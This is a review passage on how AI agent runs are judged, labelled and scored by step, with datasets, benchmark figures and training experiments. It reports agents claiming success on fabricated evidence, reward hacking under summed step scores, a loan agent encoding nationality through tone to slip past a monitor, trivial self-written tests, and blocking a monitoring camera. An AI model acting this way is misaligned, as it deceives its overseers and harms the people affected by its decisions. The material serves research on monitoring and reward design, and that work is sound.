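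Long runs are especially hard to judge when the judge has to read images. Wan and colleagues gave a small judge the one screenshot that showed whether the task was complete. When they added other screenshots from the same run, its F1 score fell from 68 to 61. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause this drop, so the problem seems to be competing detail, not just length. Their own judge works from a written timeline and looks up one screenshot at a time. Without those lookups, its F1 score for finding wrong steps fell from 45.7 to 38.7.

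The agent's own account can mislead a judge as well. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 computer-use runs, asking only whether each run had succeeded. The judges were much more likely to accept a failed run than to reject a successful one, especially when the agent had declared the task complete. They relied more on what the agent wrote than on what the screen showed. On the hardest runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time.

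## Who&When and TRAIL: what it takes to find the faulty step

The annotators of AgentProcessBench judged every step of a run, but when a run has failed, a company may only need to know which step caused the failure, so that an engineer can fix it. Two datasets from 2025, Who&When and TRAIL, contain runs in which people marked where things went wrong. They provide the best available figures for how long people take to produce such labels, though researchers have since questioned what some of the labels measure.

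### What the annotators marked

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset built from 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents take turns on a shared task. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents to suit the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. The tasks were questions that require searching for information.

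Each label names the *decisive error*, the mistake that cost the run its success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would rescue the run:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

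Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong order, reads the wrong delivery date from it and refuses a valid refund. Switching to the right order at either of the first two steps would have led to the correct decision, so the label goes to the earlier one, opening the wrong order.

To apply this definition, annotators have to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If an agent searched the web and found no answer, they have to visit the same sites to see whether the information was there. If several agents made mistakes, the annotators have to decide which mistakes the system could have recovered from.

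Three experts on AI agents divided the logs equally. Each recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, and flagged any uncertain labels, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's total. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and finally each checked another's labels for consistency.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead marks every error in a run. Its dataset has 148 runs in which agents answered questions from GAIA or fixed bugs from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging found 841 errors. They recorded each error's location, type, evidence and impact, and rated each run on reliability, security, planning and how well the agent followed instructions.

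TRAIL comes entirely from employees of Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and so has an interest in showing that agent runs are hard to check. They published the data, so others can test that conclusion. They also gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to produce more errors. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of the dataset's errors, and a company shouldn't expect the same mix from its own agents.

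### What models scored

In 2025, models did badly on both datasets. On Who&When, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, the best of three methods for that task. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the faulty step, with 14.2% accuracy. On Magentic-One's runs, some of which exceed 90 steps, no method found the right step more than 9% of the time.

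When Zhang and colleagues accepted any step within five of the correct one, accuracy on Magentic-One's runs rose to 43%. All three methods also correctly identified which of its agents most often made the decisive error. So even if labels are too unreliable to explain any single failure, a company could use them to learn which part of its system needs work.

The best model on TRAIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. That figure understates how well it located errors, because a model had to get both the location and the type of an error right to score. On location alone, Gemini's accuracy was 55% on the GAIA runs and 24% on the coding runs. The coding runs average more than 600,000 tokens in their raw format, which was too long for three of the eight models to process.

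Scores on Who&When have since improved a lot. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected published results and found that the best system now identifies the faulty step in 51.6% of runs by the algorithm-built teams and 29.3% of runs by Magentic-One.

Some of the remaining difficulty comes from missing information, because Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of Who&When's cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool logs and a working copy of each system. A model that could search the complete record found the decisive step 30.3% of the time, compared with 17% from the outputs alone. Letting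 it rerun the system to test its hypotheses raised this to 33.3%.

These scores are for a judge that was given the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy fell to 26.1%, or 27.6% with reruns. A company investigating a complaint would often not have the correct answer.

### The price of a label

The three Who&When experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours annotating runs, a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27.5 minutes per run. TRAIL took about four times as long per run. An annotator spent 30 minutes on a GAIA run or 40 on a coding run, and four rounds of verification added 20 minutes each, bringing the total to 110 or 120 minutes.

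*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) converts these times into money at an assumed $20 an hour, which gives about $9.20 per run for Who&When and $38 for TRAIL. It describes the 27.5 minutes as the time each annotator spent on each run, but that is the total for all three annotators, and the $9.20 is correct on that basis.

The table scales both rates up to two numbers of runs. The smaller would be enough for a modest test set, and the larger is the number of solutions Lightman and colleagues used to train their PRM.

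| | At Who&When's rate | At TRAIL's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 27.5 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 200 runs | 92 hours | 383 hours |
| 200 runs at $20 an hour | $1,800 | $7,700 |
| 200 runs at $100 an hour | $9,200 | $38,000 |
| 75,000 runs | 34,000 hours | 144,000 hours |
| 75,000 runs at $20 an hour | $0.7 million | $2.9 million |
| 75,000 runs at $100 an hour | $3.4 million | $14 million |

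The $20 rate is realistic for people with a computing background. Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per run for 30 to 40 minutes of annotation, or about $22 an hour. A company that needs a nurse to judge insurance approvals or a lawyer to judge contracts should expect to pay more. The $100 rate is a round number chosen to illustrate specialist work, not a measured wage.

Few companies could review 75,000 runs at either rate, but most could review 200. The refund shop would probably spend less than the table suggests, because its runs have only six steps and follow a written procedure. Much of TRAIL's time also went on verification. With one annotator and no verification, the average would be about 35 minutes.

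TRAIL's annotators didn't check facts outside the log, and Deshpande and colleagues note that doing so would take longer. Checking whether a kettle really arrived broken, for example, would require looking beyond the log.

### How far people agree

The best measure of agreement on the decisive step comes from TraceElephant, where experts first labelled the runs independently. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. It is defined as

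$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. At 0.64, the experts disagreed about 36% as much as they would have by chance. They later settled the uncertain cases together, as the Who&When experts had. Agreement was higher on AgentProcessBench (kappa 0.767), but its annotators had suggestions from models and judged each step separately.

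TRAIL's evidence of agreement is weaker. When reviewers went over 63 of the runs, they changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the steps, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers were revising existing labels, which may have anchored their judgments. Most steps in the dataset also contain no error, so the share of changed labels could be low even if reviewers disagreed about many of the faulty steps.

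People can also disagree about which step is at fault because they define fault differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to catch such mistakes, lets it through. Who&When's definition assigns the fault to the first agent, since correcting its step would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues, assigns it to the second, because the system could still have recovered until then.

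The same problem would arise if the refund shop added a final check before each payment. If the agent skipped the identity check and the final check didn't catch the omission, the shop would have to decide which failure its annotators should label. If it wanted to fix both, it would do better to have them label every error, as TRAIL does.

### Letting a model write the first draft

Labelling takes less work when a model proposes the labels and people correct them. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method on coding agents that work in a computer terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and listed its evidence. Two people then independently read each failed run in full, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. The resulting dataset has 1,184 labelled failed runs, more than six times as many as Who&When.

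The two reviewers agreed well, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label, but both started from the same draft, so some of that agreement may come from anchoring.

Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) built *Annotrace*, a tool that companies could use for the same purpose. It reads logs in six common formats and breaks each run into steps. A model suggests questions to ask about each step, based on ten sample runs, and the user can edit them. The model then drafts the answers, and a person can change any of them. The tool records whether each answer came from the model or a person, so a company can count how many of the model's answers its staff changed.

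In one example, a team of agents correctly names the actor Bill McCutcheon. Along the way, it wastes eight rounds of searching, and one agent concludes that he was a software engineer but answers "yes" when asked whether he was an actor.

The model drafts labels for a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call. Huang and colleagues also report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 between two models on 22 answers from six runs. These figures provide almost no evidence about whether people would agree with the drafts.

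Draft labels save writing time, but someone still has to read each run, and reading takes a large part of the total time. Even if drafts cut TRAIL's labelling time per run by three-quarters, labelling 75,000 runs would take about 36,000 hours.

Ma and colleagues avoid human labelling by generating tasks whose correct actions are known in advance. Their agents solve puzzles in imaginary escape rooms, and software compares each action with the correct one. The shop could do something similar with invented refunds, at almost no cost per label once it had built the simulator. The shop would still need some human labels from real runs, because invented customers may not confuse the agent in the ways real ones do.

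### Always blaming the last step

A method may be highly accurate at finding the faulty step without analyzing the run. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs was less accurate on all three sets.

The reason is how the labels are made. The runs come from τ-bench, which tests agents on airline and retail customer service by checking the final state of a database. To find the decisive step, software replays a failed run up to each point, then applies the correct actions and checks whether the database can still reach the right state. The decisive step is the agent's action at the first point where it no longer can.

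In most failed runs, no step made failure unavoidable. If the refund agent pays £400 instead of £40, following the correct procedure afterwards won't undo the payment, so the payment is the decisive step. But if the agent looks up the order and then passes the customer to a human colleague without paying, the shop can still pay the £40, so failure is still avoidable. Naagarajan and Streif call this an *omission* and, by convention, label the step where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run.

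Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. When Naagarajan and Streif tested position rules only on failures with a confirmed step, the best rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%). The test covered only 38 failures, but the result fits the explanation that the last-step rule had succeeded because of the labelling convention.

The 96% result is partly circular, as Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge. Their convention puts the faulty-step labels near the end of a run, so a rule that always names the last step scores well. Some of the runs also have only one step, which is both the first and the last. The result shows how a test can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about Who&When and TRAIL, whose annotators chose the faulty steps by reading. In Who&When, always naming the last step is right on 12% of Magentic-One's runs, and always naming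 the first step is right on 16% of the algorithm-built teams' runs. The best such rule on TRAIL scores 10% or less.

The 11% figure comes from a small Llama model that often gave up, so it doesn't apply to agents in general. In a newer version of the benchmark, replay found a decisive step in 63% of GPT-4.1's retail failures and 87% of its telecom failures.

### A corrected score

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting what a rule could achieve without reading the run:

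$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}.$$

The position rules always select the first, middle or last step as the faulty one. Evaluators can choose the best rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half and average over many such splits, so that the rule is never tested on the runs used to choose it. A method that scores 53% where the best rule scores 88% has a corrected score of −35 points.

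The table shows ten published results on Who&When with the correction applied. RAFFLES, AgenTracer, CORRECT and CHIEF are systems built to locate failures. A result survives if the 95% interval around its corrected score is entirely above zero.

| Method | Right step | Corrected score | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm-built teams** | | | |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
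| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given it | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best method of Zhang and colleagues | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| **Magentic-One** | | | |
| CHIEF | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best method of Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

Six of the ten survive the correction, so at least some of the progress since 2025 is real. But the correction depends on which rules are allowed. On the algorithm-built teams, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, which beats the best method in the original study. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still do clearly better than 26%.

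Low scores can also be misleading if the judge and the annotators define the faulty step differently. Naagarajan and Streif told one judge, an open Mistral model, that when an agent gives up, the label belongs on the step where it gave up. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It still did worse than the last-step rule, but it made most of its original errors on the first set because it hadn't been given the convention.

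If most of the refund shop's labelled faults are on the payment step, a rule that always picks that step will score well without using the log. Before paying for a judge, the shop should compare it with this rule, which is easy to do.

### Failures that raise no alarm

All of these methods for finding the faulty step start from a run that someone already knows has failed. In a *silent failure*, the agent leaves the task undone, but there is no error message and its closing reply looks normal. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's airline runs, the agent looks up the customer's details and politely transfers the conversation to a human without making the change the customer asked for.

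Coding agents can work for a long time before a failure shows. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent tries to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command fails but prints nothing, and the agent assumes it worked. It then builds an entire website in the wrong place and sees its first error message at step 23.

Across all 1,184 failed coding runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, recovery was no longer observed after about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent also claimed success on fabricated evidence, usually after the run was beyond recovery, so a company that relies on an agent's own report would miss these failures.

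Catching such failures while the agent works is difficult. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read runs up to a certain step and predict whether they were already beyond recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the doomed runs when given only the task's name. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 29%. For failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. The model flagged fewer than one in ten failures before the run was beyond recovery. The shop should therefore give any live checker its written procedure, though a checker this weak would still miss most failures.

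### Reading the model's internal state

Naagarajan and Streif tried a monitor that looks inside the agent's model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The monitor records these just before each action and measures how far they are from the average in successful runs. If $h_{t,j}$ is the *j*-th of *d* activations at step *t*, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation in successful runs, the distance is

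$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_{t,j}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}.$$

A typical step in a successful run scores about 1. A run's score is the highest $z_t$ among its steps. The monitor needs some runs that the company knows went well, but no labelled failures.

The table compares it with other signals on 660 customer-service runs. The measure is again AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

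| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Difference between the run's text and successful text | 0.551 |
| LLM judge (Mistral, 24 billion parameters) | 0.433 |

The activations did best, but counting steps came fairly close, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The judge did no better than chance because successful and failed runs can end with the same polite handover, and it couldn't check the database to tell them apart. A judge with access to the shop's order system should do better.

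On runs without tool errors, the hardest kind to catch, the activation monitor scored only 0.624. All these results come from a weak agent that succeeded in 64 of the 660 runs, so they may not apply to the much more capable agents that companies now use.

False alarms are a problem here too. Naagarajan and Streif's best combination of signals caught 63% of failures but also flagged 10% of successful runs. If 5% of runs failed, about one alarm in four would indicate a real failure, and if 1% failed, about one in 17 would. They recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people review first, not to replace review.

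Most companies couldn't use this monitor. To read activations, a company has to run the model on its own machines or use a provider that exposes them, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use closed models. For a company that does run an open model, the monitor takes only about a thousandth of a second per run.

Labels help more when the aim is to find individual faulty actions. On the escape-room runs, Ma and colleagues found that a conventional classifier trained on labelled actions reached an AUROC of 0.88, while Gemma 4 models judging without examples scored 0.54 to 0.60. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the faulty actions occurred in puzzles the agents went on to solve.

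The activation monitor could easily miss a fault like the skipped identity check if the shop chose its reference runs by outcome, because many of those runs might contain the same fault.

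## Training agents on step scores: data analysis and loan decisions

Step labels that help engineers find faults can also be used to train agents to avoid those faults. Few companies train agents this way yet, and DeepSeek gave up on process reward models (PRMs) partly because training with them led to reward hacking. Experiments in data analysis, loan decisions and web browsing show when step scores improve an agent and when the agent learns to exploit them.

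### From score to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the actions that earned more reward than usual more likely. With step scores, each step earns a reward and the final result earns another. An action usually gets credit for everything from that step onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} r_j + R,$$

where $r_j$ is the score of step *j*, *T* is the last step and *R* is the reward for the outcome. Many systems also shrink later rewards slightly.

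Adding up the step scores rewards the agent for taking more steps. Suppose a refund takes three steps: verifying the customer, looking up the order and paying. A correct payment to the right person earns an outcome reward of 1, and the scorer gives 0.8 to each harmless repeated step.

| Run | Step scores | Outcome | Sum of steps + outcome | Worst step + outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies, looks up, pays | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
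| Verifies, looks up, rereads the order four times, never pays | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Looks up and pays without verifying, rereads the order four times | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

With sums, training favours the agent that never pays. The model in *Stop Summation* went wrong in a similar way.

If the process reward is the score of the worst step, extra steps can't raise it, and the correct run ranks first. But one bad step then caps the reward for the rest of the run. A run that repairs its mistake earns no higher process reward than one that leaves it uncorrected, so training does less to teach the agent to recover. The scorer can also give a sound run a low process reward by misjudging a single step.

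Averaging the scores removes most of the reward for padding, but the agent can still offset a bad step by adding good ones. In the third run, rereading the order raises the average step score from 0.1 to 0.57.

### A scorer that runs code

*Rewarding the Scientific Process*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, uses an average. It presents DataPRM, a PRM with 4 billion parameters for agents that analyse data by writing and running code.

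On this work, general PRMs passed code that ran without an error message but gave the wrong result. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a deforestation map, but the zone was missing. The PRMs also marked down useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning from the error message that the column doesn't exist.

DataPRM can run code to check a step. A correct step gets a label of 1, an error that the agent can correct after feedback gets 0.5, and an error that leads to a dead end gets 0. Models did most of the labelling. One model attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept only the tasks on which its answers differed. The same model drafted labels, people checked the kinds of error it had found, and a second model used those errors as examples when assigning the final labels. In 100 spot checks, the labels were right 86% of the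 time. The process produced more than 7,000 training examples.

The researchers first used DataPRM to choose among attempts. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions.

| Method | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 33.1% | 36.9% |
| Mathematics PRM, 7 billion parameters | 29.6% | 24.0% |
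| Mathematics PRM, 72 billion parameters | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 40.9% |

The mathematics PRMs did worse when they had more attempts to choose from. DataPRM kept improving, but it beat the majority vote by only about three points. With 16 attempts to choose from, it solved 20 of 78 scientific tasks from ScienceAgentBench, compared with 18 for the majority vote and 19 for the LLM judge. The paper's headline gains of 11 points on DABStep and 7 on ScienceAgentBench are larger, presumably because they compare DataPRM with a single attempt.

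Running code helped most when there were few attempts. With four attempts, a version that only reasoned about the code scored 33.8%. Letting it run code raised the score to 36.7%, and adding the middle label raised it to 37.1%. Such thorough checking uses about 21,500 tokens per judgement, three times as many as a PRM that only reads uses.

### When every attempt succeeds

For training, the researchers gave equal weight to the outcome and the average step score:

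$$r_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The agent attempts each task four times. Training subtracts the average reward of the four runs from each run's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards. It then reinforces or discourages every step in a run equally, so the step scores only help rank whole runs more finely than the outcome does, and training doesn't use them to pick out which steps to change.

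Step scores can still teach the agent a lot when outcomes tie. Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts in a simulator and pays the right customer every time, but verifies the customer's identity only once. With outcome rewards alone, all four runs score 1, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them. Suppose the average step score is 1 for the run with the check and 0.6 for the others. Averaging outcome and step scores gives total rewards of 1 and 0.8, which become +1.73 and −0.58 after subtracting the mean of the four totals and dividing by their standard deviation. Training then makes the identity check more likely, even though skipping it never changed the outcome in these runs.

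The same adjustment amplifies the scorer's biases. If all four runs included the check and the scorer rated one slightly higher for its confident wording, that run would also get +1.73, however small the difference. As the agent succeeds more often, more groups of runs differ only in ways like this, and the scorer's biases have more influence on what the agent learns.

Trained this way, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two benchmarks of questions about data tables. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* reports that both scores were higher than with outcome rewards alone. Training on outcomes stopped raising the reward after about 200 training steps, by which time the agent's attempts had become much less varied. Tied rewards may be part of the reason, because four similar attempts usually all succeed or all fail.

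The method relies on an answer key. If DataPRM's score for the last step contradicts the outcome, the outcome replaces it, which limits how much the agent can gain by exploiting errors in the scoring. The results are therefore good evidence for adding step scores to a reliable outcome check, but weak evidence for using step scores alone. In a company, an analyst often has to find the right table first and may never learn whether the answer was correct.

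### Reward and quality on 3,360 runs

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026), a test from June 2026, is closer to company work. Agents had to build predictive models from tables, for example to identify bank customers who are likely to leave, and submit code that worked on raw data. Eight AI models attempted ten tasks in seven setups, six times each, a total of 3,360 runs. A hidden test measured quality on a scale where 0 matches a simple baseline and 1 matches a reference solution.

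The process reward has three parts. Accuracy on validation data, which the agent doesn't train its models on, counts for 55%. Automated checks of the code and working methods count for 30%, and the plan counts for 15%. Serious violations, such as letting the target variable leak into the inputs, reduce a step's reward to zero. Some setups showed agents the reward as they worked, but nobody trained the agents on it.

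The reward was only loosely related to quality. Within each task, the rank correlation between the reward earned along the way and the hidden-test result averaged 0.18, where 1 would mean that both ranked the runs in the same order. This relation depended mostly on the accuracy part. When Tsymbalov and colleagues recalculated the reward from one part at a time, the correlation was 0.24 for accuracy, 0.12 for the plan and 0.05 for the code checks, the last of which was too small to distinguish from zero.

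The parts most like process supervision were therefore the least informative about the result. They can still be useful, because a company may want reproducible code whether or not it predicts better. But training on them could improve compliance without improving the predictions.

The table compares some of the setups, including two in which the researchers told agents to maximise the reward. A run without a valid final result gets a quality score of zero.

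| Setup | Process reward | Hidden-test quality |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.475 | 0.536 |
| Agent without set stages | 0.647 | 0.527 |
| Agent that chooses among set stages | 0.600 | 0.754 |
| Same, told to maximise the reward | 0.602 | 0.704 |
| Same, also told the names of the criteria | 0.614 | 0.715 |

A company that chose its setup by process reward would have picked the agent without set stages, which had the lowest quality of the seven main setups. That agent built good models when it finished properly, but 31% of its runs didn't end in a valid submission.

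Telling agents to maximise the reward barely raised it and lowered quality by 0.04 to 0.05. In a harsher test with 120 runs, the researchers told agents to care only about the reward and deliberately not solve the task. Compared with matching ordinary runs, the reward fell by 0.027 and quality by 0.083. The reward's design partly explains its fall, since more than half of it depends on accuracy, which an agent sacrifices by neglecting the task. Even so, in 10 of 40 combinations of model and task, these agents gained some reward that the checks didn't catch.

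These results are more reassuring about prompted agents than about trained ones. An agent limited to eight actions per run has far less chance to find out what the hidden checks miss than an agent in training does. The hostile agents also never tried a forbidden action, so the test doesn't show whether the checks would have stopped one.

Tsymbalov and colleagues used an early version of the environment to screen models for their own organisation, which brings the work closer to a real workflow than most benchmarks. But its tables come from competitions, public collections and a data generator. The environment also leaves out personal-data handling, access rights and tests for unfair bias.

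### Hidden signals in loan summaries

In a Google DeepMind experiment on unfair bias, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025, *MONA*) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to process short, artificial applications for a $5,000 loan. In the first step, the agent summarises the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second model monitors the summary and penalises any reference to it. In the second step, the agent sees only its summary and accepts or rejects the loan.

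The researchers rigged the loan decisions so that the correct one was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The correct decisions matched a simple financial test, whether income exceeds expenses, 70% of the time. An agent could therefore be right every time by using nationality, but only about 70% of the time without it.

The table shows how much credit different summaries receive, with a wrong decision counted as 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a summary credit for the decision that follows it, but MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, does not.

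| Summary | Monitor's score | Expected reward for the decision | Credit, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves nationality out | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hints at it undetected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States it | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which leaves $355. The agent praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that the margin was extremely low when an otherwise identical applicant was English.

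To confirm that nationality affected the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The agent's score dropped sharply. A company that inspected only the monitor's scores would have thought the agent was following the rule.

In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention nationality, and still hinted at it through tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding the final decision can teach an agent to evade a step check, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty made the agent hide the information.

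### Credit without hindsight

MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The reward for each step is

$$r_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t^{I} + r_t^{A},$$

where $r_t^I$ is the step's immediate reward and $r_t^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next, and later rewards don't flow back to the step. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. In the loan task, the monitor's score serves as the approval for the summary.

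Agents trained with MONA made about as many correct decisions as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to their score. The result held in all five repetitions. MONA used the same step and outcome rewards as ordinary training, so the improvement came from how it assigned credit.

In a second experiment, the agent wrote tests for a simple Python exercise and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The agent trained with MONA did worse on its own tests but better on a separate set the researchers held back. The exercises were short, and the researchers had prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. But companies that let a coding agent write its own tests give it the same incentive to make them trivial.

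MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, such as putting the hint in the summary and then using it in the decision. It doesn't prevent a fault that is rewarded within a single step. If the refund agent pays an unverified customer and the overseer approves the payment, MONA will reinforce that behavior.

The approval also has to be independent of results. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model complete each application and using the reward for the copy's decision as the summary's approval score. The agent quickly learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Rollout labels also depend on results, so a company that wanted MONA's protection would need people or an LLM judge to assess each step on its merits instead.

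### What the agent no longer learns

In the loan task, an agent trained with MONA loses only the accuracy that came from discrimination. In other tasks, it could also miss good strategies that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

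The agent can still surpass the people it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over after it, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much on average as the expert. At each step, the agent picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position, which may differ from the expert's own choice. Real approval scores will be less accurate, but the method still worked in a toy game when the researchers added a lot of noise to the scores and let the agent look a few steps ahead.

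MONA's developers considered it probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a company can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all. Discrimination in lending is arguably such a case.

The loan task is much simpler than a lender's workflow. It has two steps, one sentence pattern for every application and a single clue that predicts the decision perfectly. Real applications contain many weaker clues to nationality, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a good one. But past lending decisions can be biased, and an agent rewarded for matching them would have a weaker form of the same incentive.

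The loan experiment seems to have no published replication. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces and extends the original paper's work in the toy game, in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole and can earn extra reward by blocking the camera that monitors it. It examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection is lost, a question the original paper left open. The answer matters to companies because outcomes are the cheapest source of labels, but a grid with two blocks resembles their work even less than the artificial loans do.

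### Noisy scores and computer use

Web agents provide some evidence that short-sighted training can improve performance. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that use websites by clicking and typing. The agent first works on live sites while the system records the screens it sees. The agent then proposes several actions for each screen, and a PRM marks each action 1 if it would advance the task and 0 if not. Training favours the actions marked 1 over the others proposed for the same screen.

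The system doesn't carry out these proposed actions, so later results can't affect the credit they receive. This makes the credit rule closely resemble MONA's, but He and colleagues chose it to avoid slow interaction with live websites. They measured task success, not multi-step reward hacking.

The table gives success rates for the smaller of two models, which has 4 billion parameters. Imitation means training the model to copy its own successful runs. In rule-based training, an action earns a reward only if it matches the action taken in a successful run.

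| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitation | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Rule-based step rewards | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

PRO-CUA did best on two of the three benchmarks, with the clearest gain on WebVoyager, whose tasks resembled its training tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, the percentages suggest a set of 72 tasks, so the lead over rule-based rewards would be five tasks. Part of the advantage comes from extra data, because a PRM can score steps from failed runs, which the other two methods discard. The paper doesn't compare PRO-CUA with training that credits earlier steps for later rewards, so the results don't show how much ignoring those rewards hurts performance.

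They argue that noisy scores do less harm in training than in live selection. Suppose a scorer misjudges 20% of actions at random, and a live system uses it to choose between one good and one bad action at each step, picking at random when the scores tie. The system chooses the good action 80% of the time, so it gets all ten steps of a run right only 11% of the time. In training, the good kind of action receives a score of 1 in 80% of cases and the bad kind in 20%. Over hundreds of examples, this difference is almost certain to show, and the trained agent no longer needs the scorer to choose for it.

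The experimental support is narrower than the argument. He and colleagues trained two agents, one scored by GPT-5-mini and the other by a small open model. GPT-5-mini approved about half the actions and the open model more than 70%, but the agents succeeded on 36.8% and 36.6% of tasks, respectively. A scorer's general strictness matters little because training compares actions within a group. This doesn't show that training tolerates wrong judgements, and He and colleagues didn't test the same scorer in both training and live selection.

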